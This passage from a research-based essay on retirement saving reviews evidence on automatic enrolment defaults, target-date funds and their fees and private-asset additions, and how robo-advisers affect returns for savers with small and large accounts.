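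An offset of 20% can cancel most of the gain from saving if the debt is expensive. Suppose a worker saves an extra $100 at a return of 5% and borrows an extra $20 on a credit card at 20%. The savings earn $5 a year and the debt costs $4, so the worker gains only $1, although an employer's match could still make the arrangement worthwhile. The lower rate of financial distress suggests that most people did not get into trouble by borrowing, but some could have done so even though the average rate was lower.

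People can also undo the policy by saving less elsewhere or taking on more debt. In a 2014 study of Denmark, Chetty and colleagues estimated that people offset 30% of increases in compulsory pension saving in these ways, and that the remaining 70% was new saving.

Choukhmane estimates that automatic enrolment improves welfare if policymakers are paternalistic, meaning they believe workers save too little for their own good, or if they care strongly about redistribution. Someone who trusts workers to balance present and future spending has less reason to favour the policy, because many workers would have caught up on their saving without it.

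### A default set too high

When the default is 2% or 3%, it is hard to tell whether lower-paid workers stay because they want to save about that much or because they find it harder to change the rate. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2010) tried to distinguish these explanations in *The Limitations of Defaults* by studying a UK company that enrolled new employees at 12% of pay.

This rate suited almost nobody, because the company matched only contributions between 12% and 18%. An employee who contributed 12% for two years received no match. One who contributed 6% in the first year and 18% in the second would have saved the same share of pay over the two years and received a match worth 6% of a year's pay. Most employees therefore had a reason to contribute less or more than this rate.

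In *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that only 25% of 671 UK employees had never changed their contribution rate from the 12% default after a year. In comparable studies of plans with a 3% default, between 33% and 71% were still at the default after about a year. About 31% of the UK employees had dropped to 4%, normally the lowest rate the plan allowed, and 10% had gone up to 18% and collected the full match.

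Employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than the researchers would have predicted from the pay of those who chose other rates. After a year, 31% of employees in the lower-paid half were at 12%, compared with 21% in the higher-paid half.

Lower-paid employees are unlikely to have stayed at 12% because it was closer to the rate they wanted. Those who changed their rate moved it by 6.9 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for higher-paid employees. Beshears and colleagues conclude that barriers such as procrastination or a lack of financial expertise explain at least part of the difference in how often the two groups stayed at 12%.

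Their evidence is limited because it comes from one company, has no comparison group, and excludes people who left the company or the plan during the year. Higher-paid employees could also more easily afford to contribute above 12%, so the match may have given them a stronger reason to act.

Staying at the default could be expensive. At the sample's median salary of £28,700, a 12% contribution took £3,444 a year before tax, compared with £1,148 at 4%. An employee who meant to switch to 4% but never did had £2,296 less to spend or save elsewhere, and received no match on the extra contributions. The default was a bad fit for these employees, but it did much less harm than a fee of the same size would have done, because the money went into their own pensions. Beshears and colleagues note that people who stayed at 12% were less likely to fall short in retirement.

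If a bad default cost everyone who stayed at it 1% of pay, it would cost the lower-paid half of this company's employees an average of 0.31% of pay and the higher-paid half 0.21%, because 31% of the first group and 21% of the second stayed at the default. The lower-paid half would lose about 50% more as a share of pay, even though the default was the same for everyone and most people in both groups did not stay at it.

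How many people opt out also depends on how easily they can leave and whether they know they are enrolled. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, studied low-income employees in Germany after the country began automatically enrolling them in its public pension system. Participation rose by 23 percentage points, but most people opted out, so low-income workers can reject a default in large numbers. The default had a stronger effect on those who did not know whether they were enrolled, and such people are unlikely to correct a bad choice made for them.

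After a year, 48% of employees at the UK company had changed their contribution rate but kept the default investments, while only 7% had changed their investments but kept the default rate. The default investments may have been a good choice, or employees may have assumed that the company knew best. If they trusted the company, they would have taken much longer to correct a poor choice of investments than a poor contribution rate.

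## Did target-date funds serve savers who never chose them?

Employees at the UK company seldom changed the investments they were given, so a default investment may shape a passive saver's results for longer than a default contribution rate does. In the US, the default investment is usually a target-date fund. The employer picks the company that runs the fund, that company picks the investments, and the saver may never look at either choice.

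### How the fund changes with age

Wells Fargo introduced the first target-date funds in 1994, according to *Target-Date Funds* (2025), a review from the investment firm Fintual. Someone who expects to retire around 2055 can hold a 2055 fund for their whole career. Its managers follow a glide path, a schedule that sets the share of the fund in stocks at each age. One common justification for holding more stocks early in a career is that future wages resemble the steady income from a bond. A young worker has many years of wages ahead and so can take more risk with savings than a 60-year-old, who has few left.

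In *Simple Allocation Rules and Optimal Portfolio Choice Over the Lifecycle* (2023), Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues model a typical target-date fund's path on Vanguard's funds. The money not in stocks is mostly in bonds.

| Age | Percentage of the fund in shares |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 90 |
| 50 | 75 |
| 60 | 60 |
| 65 | about 50 |
| 70 | about 32 |
| 71 and over | 30 |

Suppose a 50-year-old has $100,000 in the fund, with $75,000 in shares and the rest in bonds. Over the next year shares rise 20% and bonds stay flat, so the account grows to $115,000, including $90,000 in shares. The share target on the path for age 51 is 73.5%, or about $84,500, so the managers sell about $5,500 of shares and buy bonds. If shares had fallen 20% instead, the managers would have bought about $2,500 of shares. In both cases the saver does nothing, yet avoids the inertia that Calvet and colleagues counted as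 a mistake and the return chasing that human advisers encouraged.

### How it became the usual default

Until 2006, most US employers that needed a default investment used a money market fund, which holds no shares. Employers knew this was a poor way to save for 40 years, but they risked a lawsuit if they put staff who had not chosen an investment into shares and the market fell. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 reduced that risk. Under the rules that followed, employers are generally not liable for investment losses if they place these staff in a "qualified default investment alternative", such as a target-date fund, a balanced fund (which keeps a roughly fixed mix of shares and bonds) or a professionally managed account. Employers must still choose the investment carefully and monitor it.

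Target-date funds held less than $8 billion in 2000. By the end of June 2026, they held $5.3 trillion (Almazora, 2026, *Vanguard teases target=date fund solution with Blackstone, Wellington*) and accounted for 45% of the assets in the pension plans Vanguard administers.

### What passive savers gained

Mitchell and Utkus (2021), in *Target-date funds and portfolio choice in 401(k) plans*, studied 1.2 million savers in 880 plans that added Vanguard's target-date funds between 2003 and 2015. A year later, about 79% of new employees held the funds where the employer enrolled new staff automatically, compared with 28% where staff had to sign up. Automatic enrolment also seems to have influenced existing employees, whom it did not directly affect. About 22% of them moved money into the funds, compared with 10% in plans without automatic enrolment, perhaps because they took the employer's choice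 as a recommendation.

People who put all their contributions into a single target-date fund tended to be younger, with low or moderate incomes and small balances, and were more likely to be women. After adjusting for such differences, Mitchell and Utkus found that these savers held 24 percentage points more in shares than savers who didn't use the funds. They held less cash and less of their employer's stock, and had almost none of the risk that comes from depending on a few companies. Their expected return was 2.3 percentage points a year higher.

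Over 30 years, a difference that large would raise retirement wealth by as much as 50%. In the researchers' example, a 30-year-old earning $35,000 and saving 10% of it would retire with nearly $300,000 without the funds and about 50% more with them.

There are several reasons to expect less than this. Target-date investors did not earn measurably more per unit of risk than other savers, so their extra return came mostly from taking more risk. The estimate also relies on returns from 1998 to 2015, when long-term government bonds beat cash by almost as much as shares did. Savers cannot count on that happening again. Employers may have introduced the funds because their staff were investing badly, so Mitchell and Utkus do not claim that the funds caused the whole difference. Vanguard supplied the data and helped support the research.

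A better test of cause and effect compares people who joined the same employer just before and just after it changed its default. Parker, Schoar and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Household Portfolios and Retirement Saving over the Life Cycle* with account records from a large US financial company. Among new enrollees aged 25 to 35, a target-date default raised the proportion of wealth in shares by 5.5 percentage points over the first two years. The effect was almost 6 points in the lowest-paid third and less than 2 points in the highest-paid third, partly because well-paid young workers already held a lot of shares. Among older workers, the new default reduced share holdings, as expected from the glide path.

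If shares earn five percentage points a year more than cash, holding an extra 6 points of a portfolio in shares raises the expected return by only about 0.3 points a year. But that is an average over everyone who joined, including people who would have invested sensibly anyway. The same average would result if one worker in fifteen moved from no shares to 90% and nobody else changed, and that worker's expected return would rise by 4.5 points a year. As with the Dutch savers who decided alone, the average benefit can be small even when the minority who would have made the worst choice benefit a lot.

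The effect faded over five years, by which point it was about the same for low-paid and high-paid workers. Workers who had joined at 25 to 34 under the new default still held nearly 3 percentage points more in shares than those who had joined under the old one. Parker and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as workers who had joined under the old default adopted target-date funds or similar portfolios. They may have copied colleagues or responded to advertising, and some employers moved existing staff into the new default. The default brought forward a change that many workers would have made later. It did not make people save more, and contribution rates after the Act were similar to before or slightly lower.

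The study covers people in the middle 80% of retirement wealth for their age. It provides little evidence about the poorest savers and none about workers without a pension account.

### What one formula for everyone costs

A target-date fund is tailored to only one fact about its investors, the year in which they expect to retire. To estimate how much investors lose as a result, Duarte and colleagues used machine learning to find the best investment decisions for simulated married couples, who faced realistic risks to their wages, health costs and investments. They then simulated the couples holding a target-date fund in their retirement accounts and measured how much worse off they were.

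On average, the best portfolio looked much like a target-date fund until about age 50. After that, the funds sold too many shares. Couples should on average have held about 60% of their retirement accounts in shares at retirement and stayed at that level, while the funds went down to 30%. But the best holding at retirement was less than 20% for a tenth of couples and about 95% or more for another tenth.

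The researchers expressed the loss as the percentage of its spending that a couple would give up every year to follow the best portfolio. They also tested an older rule of thumb, keeping two thirds of the account in shares at every age.

| | Target-date fund | Two thirds in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Couple adjusts all its other decisions to suit | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Couple adjusts nothing else | 2.8% | 2.2% |

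A couple that spends $50,000 a year would lose $850 to $1,400 a year with the target-date fund. In a newer summary, Duarte and colleagues estimate a higher possible gain from moving to the best portfolio, of up to 3.5% to 3.7% of spending.

Unsophisticated savers are more like the couple that adjusts nothing else, and that couple did slightly better with the fixed rule than with the glide path. Most of the benefit of a target-date default may therefore come from putting passive savers into a diversified mix with plenty of shares, and little from changing the mix with age.

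The losses were similar across income levels, at about 2.7% for lower-paid couples and 3.0% for higher-paid ones if they adjusted nothing else. Income also had little effect on the best portfolio, so an employer that knew each worker's age and pay could not improve the formula much. The best portfolio depended most on a couple's total wealth, the state of the economy and share prices relative to dividends. Few people who accept a default could use that information themselves, so the best portfolio is not a realistic alternative for them.

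The simulated couples are also unusually well off. They have two stable incomes and reach 65 with about $2 million, while real households of the same generation averaged around $600,000. When the researchers made the couples more impatient, so that they saved less, following the simple formula hurt them somewhat more.

Other economists reject the glide path altogether. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty calculate that target-date investors would need to save 61% more before retirement to do as well as people who held only shares, including foreign ones, throughout their lives. That strategy would suit few nervous savers, because they might sell everything in a crash. But specialists cannot agree on whether a 65-year-old should have half their savings in shares or all of them, so passive savers are taking a lot on trust.

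### Funds with the same date and different risks

The companies that run target-date funds also differ in how much risk they take, and not always for the saver's benefit. Balduzzi and Reuter (2017), in *Heterogeneity in Target Date Funds*, looked at the 2009 returns of 67 funds with target dates of 2015 or 2020. The funds earned 25.1% on average, but the best beat the worst by 23.5 percentage points. Two people with $10,000 each and the same retirement date could have ended the year $2,350 apart because their employers had picked different funds.

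Fund companies took more risk after the Pension Protection Act, especially those that had entered the market after 2006 and had few customers. Balduzzi and Reuter attribute this to incentives, because new money flowed mainly to funds whose returns had exceeded what their market exposure would predict. A company with few customers could gain a lot of business if an unusual bet succeeded and lose little if it failed, but a failed bet reduced savers' pensions.

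Differences in risk could be useful if employers chose funds to suit their staff. An employer in a volatile industry might want a cautious fund so that its workers are less likely to lose their jobs and savings together. Balduzzi and Reuter checked the menus of thousands of plans in 2010 and found little sign that employers chose this way. The risk of the fund a plan offered had more to do with the size of the company that kept the plan's records and whether the fund came from one of the smaller target-date providers.

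In a simulation where employers had, in effect, picked a fund company at random, a saver had up to a 24% chance of ending at least 15% behind an identical saver in a benchmark fund after 45 years.

About 96% of plans with target-date funds offered them from only one company. A worker who disliked the fund could not switch to a competitor's version and had to build a portfolio from the rest of the menu, which averaged about 26 funds in the plans Mitchell and Utkus studied. Sophisticated savers can do that, but passive savers hold whatever the employer picked.

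Regulators can narrow these differences. Chile's pension reform makes target-date funds the national default. According to *Target-Date Funds*, the regulator there must set a benchmark glide path and limit how far each fund may depart from it.

### Fees and in-house funds

A target-date fund normally invests in other funds, most of them from the same company. Balduzzi and Reuter compare the two market leaders, Vanguard and Fidelity. Vanguard built its target-date funds from five cheap index funds, while Fidelity's original series used as many as 27 actively managed funds. Fidelity added an index version in 2009.

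The company that runs a target-date fund has a conflict of interest, because it decides which funds the target-date fund buys and earns fees on the ones it runs itself. It can also use savers' money to support a new or unpopular fund that outside investors would avoid. If the company also keeps the plan's records and helps the employer choose which funds to offer, it has a further reason to keep its own weak funds in the plan. A passive saver is unlikely to notice any of this, because the account shows only one fund with a year in its name.

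Small differences in fees add up over a career. Someone who saves $3,000 a year for 40 years and earns 5% after fees ends up with about $362,000. If fees are half a percentage point higher, the total is about $321,000, or 11% less.

Mitchell and Utkus's favourable results come entirely from funds that charged less than 0.20% a year, so they don't show that expensive funds would help passive savers as much. By 2020, just over half of all target-date money was in index strategies, which suggests many savers did get a cheap fund. The Oregon pension plan's results are somewhat reassuring about savers who didn't, since its target-date funds held actively managed investments and still beat what brokers' clients earned.

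### Adding private assets

Fund companies can also change what passive savers own long after the savers join. Balduzzi and Reuter cite a 2014 study by Elton and colleagues, which found that target-date funds were increasingly likely to invest in emerging markets, property and commodities. The current dispute is over private assets, such as stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange and loans made outside the banking system.

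In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Labor Department to revisit its guidance on private assets in 401(k) plans. The department proposed a rule on 30 March 2026. According to *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026), the rule would give legal protection to employers who add private assets to a plan if they first consider performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity. The final version went to the White House on 5 November and was still under review in early December.

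Vanguard is already developing a target-date fund with the private-asset manager Blackstone and the investment firm Wellington, though Almazora notes that Vanguard has not announced the fees or a launch date. In *Alternatives gain traction in 401(k) plans as DOL rules open the door*, Randall (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of those running workplace plans wanted to know more about adding alternative investments.

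Supporters argue that people saving for decades can hold assets that are hard to sell, and should be compensated for doing so. Vanguard's researchers projected that putting 10% to 20% of a target-date fund into private assets could raise retirement wealth by 7% to 22% after fees over 40 years. *Private market allocations in 401(k) plans can lift retirement outcomes* (Randall, 2026) reports that modelling by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, found a 13% gain from private equity, but the institute warned that the design of the glide path may matter more. *Should you fear private market assets in your 401(k)?* (Antonelli, 2026) defends the proposed rule, arguing that it would give employers a clearer legal basis for evaluating these investments.

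Vanguard's projection assumes access to managers with above-average skill, who would have to outperform by a wide margin. Someone who saves the same amount every year and would otherwise earn 5% a year needs about 0.3 percentage points of extra annual return to have 7% more wealth after 40 years, and about 0.8 points to have 22% more. If the smaller gain comes from holding 10% in private assets and the larger one from holding 20%, those assets would have to beat whatever they replaced by roughly three to four percentage points a year after fees.

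Research does not show that private equity can be relied on to do this. *401(k) Plan Investments*, a November 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reviewed studies of private equity and found no consensus on whether it outperforms listed shares, or even on how to compare the two. Some studies found that it did better, by widely varying amounts, and others that it did worse after accounting for risk or fees. When Wellington proposed an earlier fund with Blackstone's private assets, analysts at the research firm Morningstar warned of "added complexity, reduced liquidity, and higher fees". Financial planners and asset managers also disagreed about the rule in their comments to the Labor Department, as Sagalow (2026) reports in *CFPs, asset managers spar over DOL's 401(k) rule*.

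Liquidity and valuation matter more in a default fund than the 40-year projections suggest, because many workers don't stay for 40 years. In the nine firms that Choi and colleagues studied, departing workers withdrew 42% of their pension money as cash. A fund has to pay them at once, so it must estimate the price of any assets that haven't traded recently. If the estimate is too high, departing workers take money from those who stay, and if it is too low, departing workers lose some of their own.

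Employers, not savers, would weigh the six factors. The proposed rule might make employers more careful by telling them what to examine, or less careful by making them harder to sue. Savers who object to private assets could still leave the fund, but they would first have to find out that it held them. GAO reports that little is known about how plan members receive information on these investments.

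## Who used robo-advisers, and who gained from them?

A robo-adviser, unlike a target-date fund, asks clients about their finances and attitude to risk. It then builds a portfolio from the answers and charges less than most human advisers. But clients usually have to sign up themselves, and few of the German brokerage's customers did so even when the advice was free.

The first commercial robo-advisers, such as Betterment and Wealthfront, appeared in the US between about 2008 and 2012. The five largest robo-advisers managed $30 billion in 2015 and $283 billion in 2020 (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024, *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*).

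### From questionnaire to portfolio

In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) describe how robo-advisers usually work. The client fills in a questionnaire about their finances, goals, risk tolerance and when they will need the money. An algorithm uses the answers to assign the client to a risk category, and each category has a model portfolio, usually made up of exchange-traded funds (funds that investors can buy and sell like shares). The service then invests new deposits and rebalances the portfolio when it drifts from the model.

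Wealthfront, the service that Reher and Sokolinski studied, gave each client one of 20 risk scores, each matched to a mix of ten funds. Older and less wealthy clients received mixes with less money in shares. At the time, Wealthfront charged nothing on accounts under $10,000 and 0.25% a year on larger ones.

Most services choose the mix with some version of mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The algorithm looks for the portfolio with the highest value of

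expected return − (risk aversion ÷ 2) × variance

Suppose a client can hold only cash and a share fund with a volatility of 20% and an expected return five percentage points a year above cash. The best proportion to hold in the fund is 0.05 ÷ (risk aversion × 0.04), where risk aversion is a number based on the questionnaire and 0.04 is the fund's variance, or volatility squared. A client with a risk aversion of 2.5 should hold 50% in shares, and a client with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 25%. If the questionnaire wrongly gives the first client a 5, that client gives up 1.25 percentage points of expected return a year.

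Such errors are plausible. Gamba and colleagues review audits of commercial services from about 2018 to 2020, which found that questionnaires were often short and that some questions did not affect the result. Two services could give a client the same risk label but very different portfolios. Clients often accepted whatever the service suggested. On one platform, investors who had previously held only shares stayed at the default of 50%, and first-time users were the least likely to change it.

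Robo-advisers can also have conflicts of interest. Many belong to banks or fund companies, which may earn money by recommending their own funds or by paying below-market interest on clients' uninvested cash. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

Services also differ in how much they leave to the client. *Robo-Advising*, a review of the research, classifies them by personalisation, client discretion, client involvement and human contact. Wealthfront makes every trade itself. In French workplace savings plans run by the asset manager Amundi, a robo-adviser sets up the first portfolio if the employee agrees, but later only emails suggestions, which the employee can ignore. An Indian brokerage's tool gives advice only when the client opens it, but the client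 can then approve all the trades with one click.

With automatic trading, clients don't have to act on advice themselves, which most of the Germans who accepted advice failed to do. But a client who doesn't check the account will not notice a bad trade.

### Who signed up

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, compared clients who used the Indian brokerage's free tool with clients who did not. The two groups were similar in age and sex, but users had larger accounts and were more active. They averaged 658 logins during the study, compared with 433 for other clients, and 186 trades, compared with 122. The stocks they bought also did slightly better, trailing the market by 2.55 percentage points over the three months after purchase, compared with 3.60 points for other clients' purchases.

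Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, which combines automated investing with human advisers, had much wealthier clients. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, studied more than 55,000 people who joined between 2015 and 2017 after managing their own investments. The median client had $407,652 invested with Vanguard.

High account minimums are one reason small savers were missing. Vanguard's service required at least $50,000, according to *Beyond Performance* by Hao, Hu and colleagues. At least three fifths of US households had less than that in liquid assets, which include cash, shares, funds and retirement accounts.

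In July 2015, Wealthfront unexpectedly cut its account minimum from $5,000 to $500, which let Reher and Sokolinski test the effect of a minimum. They defined the middle class as the second and third fifths of US households by liquid assets, roughly $1,000 to $42,000. After the cut, this group's share of new clients rose by 16 percentage points, more than doubling. The number of wealthier clients did not fall.

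Before Wealthfront cut its minimum deposit, more than half of its middle-class clients had opened their accounts with exactly the required $5,000, which suggests that many would have preferred to start with less. This clustering disappeared after the cut. The new clients' interest also seemed to last, since 98% kept their accounts open until the study ended in February 2016.

The cut brought in almost nobody from the poorest fifth, whose liquid assets were below $1,000. Someone with $800 would have had to invest 63% of it to open an account. In the researchers' model, this is too much for such households to risk, so staying out may have been sensible.

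BangNiTou, a service in China, had an even lower minimum of about $114 to $143. It was a joint venture between Vanguard and Ant Group inside the payment app Alipay. Hao and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the roughly one million people who registered in the second half of 2020. The sampled users had an average age of 31 and median assets of about $3,467, less than 1% of the median for Vanguard's American clients.

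This shows that a robo-adviser can attract small savers, but not necessarily the least sophisticated ones. BangNiTou's users were poorer than other robo-advisers' clients, but they may have been wealthier or better informed than the Alipay users who didn't register. Alipay said it had more than a billion users, so only about one in a thousand registered during those six months.

Uptake was also low in France, where employers decided whether to offer the robo-adviser and employees decided whether to accept it. *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) reports that 646,884 employees had received the offer by November 2018. About 190,000 started to sign up, but only 14,635 subscribed. That is 2.3% of those offered the service, close to the share of German customers who acted on their free advice.

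Among employees who started to sign up, those with small accounts were more likely to finish. The sample included everyone who subscribed but only about one in nine of those who dropped out. In that sample, 45% of employees with €845 in their accounts (the 25th percentile) subscribed, compared with 35% of those with €16,800 (the 75th percentile). The figures exclude about 457,000 employees who never started to sign up, so they do not show whether poorer employees were more likely to use the service overall.

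### What users gained

Rossi and Utkus found that after clients joined Vanguard's service, the average proportion of their portfolios in index funds rose from 46% to 81%. International funds rose from 11% to 31%, and cash fell from 19% to 2%. Clients' Sharpe ratios, which measure expected return per unit of risk, improved by 16%, mostly because their portfolios became less volatile.

For a portfolio with a volatility of 10% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, an improvement of that size is worth about 0.6 percentage points a year at the same level of risk. Vanguard charged most clients 0.30% a year for the service. Average fund charges fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, but this saving was smaller than the service's fee. Clients also spent about six fewer hours managing their investments, which the researchers value at $450 a year.

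The Vanguard clients who gained most had previously held few shares, few index funds and few foreign investments. They were also more likely to join and less likely to leave, whereas the German customers with the worst past results were less likely to accept advice. One explanation for the difference is that every Vanguard client spoke to a human adviser before joining. An earlier draft, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), reports that contact with human advisers made people much more likely to sign up.

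Nearly all of these clients were well off, so we can learn little from the results about poor savers. Rossi and Utkus also call their findings descriptive rather than causal, because people chose when to join. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.

In India, the benefits depended strongly on how diversified clients already were. D'Acunto and colleagues found that clients who had held one or two stocks roughly doubled that number on average after using the tool. Their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns relative to the market. Clients who had held more than ten stocks saw no significant change in returns, but they traded more and paid the brokerage more in fees. The tool therefore helped the least diversified clients and may have left some of the better investors slightly worse off.

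Many people changed little, which the average does not show. Only about 38% of clients with one or two stocks held more stocks after using the tool.

To test whether the tool caused these changes, the researchers looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote it, and compared clients who answered and used the tool with clients who missed the call. The least diversified clients again added stocks, but this time volatility did not detectably fall. This comparison is still imperfect because it leaves out people who answered the phone and declined to use the tool.

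The French data allow a more direct comparison of small and large savers, and small savers gained more. Bianchi and Brière found that subscribing raised annual returns after fees by 3.45 percentage points for employees with €845 in their accounts and by 2.03 points for those with €16,800. The proportion held in shares rose by 6.8 points in small accounts and 2.6 points in large ones.

About 60% of the gain for small accounts came from changes in how employees rebalanced over time. The researchers estimated this by comparing subscribers with employees who started to sign up but then declined the service, and who already held roughly what the robo-adviser recommended. Rebalancing may be worth less in other periods, because the data run from 2016 to mid-2021 and anyone the service prompted to buy shares after the 2020 crash did well very quickly.

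Employees with the lowest returns before the service began gained 5.95 points, while those with the highest gained 1.17. This comparison probably exaggerates how much the robo-adviser helped people who invested badly, because returns over the ten months before the launch partly reflected luck, and unlucky investors would have tended to recover anyway.

In an earlier study of the same service, *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice*, Brière and Bianchi (2022) compared subscribers with employees whose firms had not offered the service. They also found larger increases in returns for people with small accounts or low variable pay. Brière works for Amundi, which runs the plans.

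The robo-adviser narrowed the gap between small and large accounts but created one between men and women. Men and women had earned similar returns before, but Bianchi and Brière estimate that men earned 0.43 points more afterwards. Women were less likely to subscribe, especially when the service proposed holding more in shares, and those who did subscribe gained 1.97 points, compared with 2.86 for men. The algorithm did not take sex into account, but it recommended that women hold less in shares because they reported less tolerance for risk, even though they had previously held about as much in shares as men. If women were only less confident in their answers, their lack of confidence was recorded as a preference for safety.

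BangNiTou's portfolios were less volatile than those its users had chosen themselves and earned more per unit of risk. Hao and colleagues found that users with stronger biases, such as expecting recent returns to continue, gained more.

Users' own investing improved too. Many kept a separate account that they managed themselves, and it became better diversified after they joined, perhaps because they copied BangNiTou's portfolios. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared people randomly shown a pop-up advertisement with people who were not shown it. American workers, by contrast, seemed no better at saving on their own after an employer enrolled them automatically. But the Chinese data end in March 2021, less than nine months after the first users in the sample joined, so the improvement may not have lasted. One of the researchers works for Ant Group.

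### Simulated robo-advisers for Belgian investors

Studies of real users cannot show what a robo-adviser would do for people who refuse to use one. *Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos* (D'Hondt, De Winne and colleagues, 2019) therefore simulated a robo-adviser for each of 20,622 clients of a Belgian brokerage between 2003 and 2012. Every three months, the simulated adviser chose among cash and the stocks and exchange-traded funds the client had held during the previous two years.

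Two simple versions did worse than the typical client. A third, which used machine learning to predict returns, did better by 3.4 percentage points a year at the median.

| Client group | Median gain, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Low income | 4.13 |
| High income | 2.76 |
| High risk aversion | 5.14 |
| Low risk aversion | 3.29 |

Only the difference by risk aversion was statistically significant. Clients with less education gained 0.63 points more than those with more education, but this difference could be due to chance.

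The simulated robo-adviser's overall gain depended on the financial crisis, when the median client lost 29% while the median robo-adviser held only cash and lost nothing. Clients did better before the crisis, when the median client earned 9.3% a year and the median robo-adviser 4.2%, and they did better again afterwards. Unlike the simulated version, most commercial services keep clients invested instead of trying to predict crashes. The study therefore provides only weak evidence about what low-income clients would gain from a typical robo-adviser.

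### Compared with an index or target-date fund

A robo-adviser is most useful to people whose alternative is a bad portfolio. Reher and Sokolinski studied 1,913 self-managed portfolios whose owners had asked Wealthfront for a free review. The median portfolio had only 8% in broad index funds. The average investor could have earned seven percentage points more a year at the same risk by investing as efficiently as Wealthfront.

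That is several times the return loss of the median Swedish investor. People who ask for a review may have unusually bad portfolios, and the estimate assumes that certain kinds of shares and bonds will continue to earn extra returns.

To estimate what the lower minimum was worth, the researchers modelled how people earn, save and invest over their lives. They measured the benefit as the percentage increase in lifetime spending that would make someone as well off as the lower minimum would.

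| New client | Gain, % of lifetime spending |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.77 |
| Aged 35 or under | 0.58 |
| Over 55 | 1.68 |
| Would otherwise hold a US share index fund | 0.72 |
| Would otherwise hold a Vanguard target-date fund | 0.23 |

Older clients gained more because they had less time to save enough for the old minimum. In the model, a 25-year-old below that minimum would have waited about 3% of their remaining working life to reach it, and a 55-year-old about half.

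The benefits went to households in the middle of the wealth distribution. Richer households could already afford the old minimum investment, and the poorest fifth still did not join after it was lowered.

For someone who spends $50,000 a year, the average gain from a robo-adviser is worth $385 a year, but only $115 if they would otherwise have held a target-date fund. A worker whose employer has chosen a good default can therefore already get most of what a robo-adviser offers, without filling in a questionnaire. The benefits are larger for people who have no workplace pension or have savings outside one.

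### Distrust of algorithms

Some people refuse or abandon robo-advisers because they don't like leaving decisions to an algorithm. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish three reasons. People may expect the algorithm to perform badly, be unsure how well it will perform, or simply find it unpleasant to deal with.

One study examined Vanguard's service, in which an algorithm manages the portfolio and a human adviser explains it. Vanguard assigned clients to advisers mainly according to how busy the advisers were, so clients of different advisers should have been similar. Some advisers had much better records of keeping clients than others. In calm markets, their clients were about 23% less likely to leave, and these advisers made even more difference in turbulent markets. The algorithm managed money the same way for every adviser's clients, so the difference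 came from human contact.

Good advisers still reduced departures among experienced clients by about 21% in calm markets. These clients had already seen how the algorithm performed, so Greig and colleagues conclude that discomfort with automation mattered more than low expectations of the algorithm. Uncertainty also mattered, particularly in falling markets.

The study compares better and worse human advisers, so it does not measure what would happen without a human adviser. Its clients were also wealthy enough to pay for an adviser, whereas a $5,000 account would generate only $15 a year in fees at Vanguard's rate of 0.30%.

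Apparent distrust of algorithms may also be distrust of the companies that run them. In research described in *Robo Advice*, an article from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, people with high trust in large corporations accepted robo-advice in 70% of cases, compared with 35% for people with low trust. Women accepted it more often than men, the opposite of the French result, so neither sex seems consistently more reluctant. People may also misjudge how they will react to automated advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found that participants followed ChatGPT's investment advice more than a professional's, yet most chose the professional when they could pick.

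### Small accounts and closed services

Automation makes small accounts cheap to run, but not necessarily profitable. An annual fee of 0.25% on $500 is $1.25, and Wealthfront did not charge accounts of that size. Reher and Sokolinski note that Wealthfront presented its lower minimum as a bet that small clients would eventually save enough to become profitable.

Other companies have stopped offering robo-advice. Investec closed its UK robo-adviser, Click & Invest, in 2019, and Goldman Sachs transferred the clients of its service, Marcus Invest, to Betterment in 2024. A transfer keeps clients invested, but after a closure they have to decide for themselves how to invest, which they may have signed up to avoid.

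### Combining uptake and gain

A group's average gain from a robo-adviser is the gain per user multiplied by the share of the group that uses it. If unsophisticated users gain more each, the robo-adviser narrows the average gap in returns unless higher uptake among sophisticated users outweighs that difference. In the French plans, small accounts gained 1.7 times as much per user as large accounts, so the gap would widen only if large savers were more than 1.7 times as likely to subscribe.

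Bianchi and Brière combined the two and estimated that the robo-adviser reduced the gap in returns between large and small accounts by 37%, from 2.27 percentage points to 1.43. But their sample contains a far higher share of subscribers than the workforce as a whole. The last two rows of the table below correct for this, assuming that employees with small and large accounts were equally likely to start signing up.

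| | Account of €845 | Account of €16,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per subscriber, points a year | 3.45 | 2.03 |
| Uptake in the sample | 45% | 35% |
| Average gain in the sample | 1.55 | 0.71 |
| Uptake among everyone offered the service | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Average gain among everyone offered the service | 0.087 | 0.035 |

The robo-adviser helped small savers more than large ones, but hardly anyone used it, so the gap fell by only about 0.05 points, or 2%, among everyone offered the service. More employees may have joined after November 2018, which would make the effect larger.

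Subscribers with larger savings still gained more in euros. The extra return was worth about €29 a year to a subscriber with €845 and about €341 to one with €16,800.

For other services, the result depends on which groups are compared. Vanguard's service probably narrowed gaps among its wealthy clients, since those with the weakest portfolios gained most and were more likely to join. But it improved returns only for people with at least $50,000, which excluded most American households. Wealthfront's lower minimum helped the middle class catch up with richer investors but did nothing for the poorest fifth. In India, the least diversified users gained most, but users as a group were already more sophisticated than other clients, so the overall effect on the gap is unclear.

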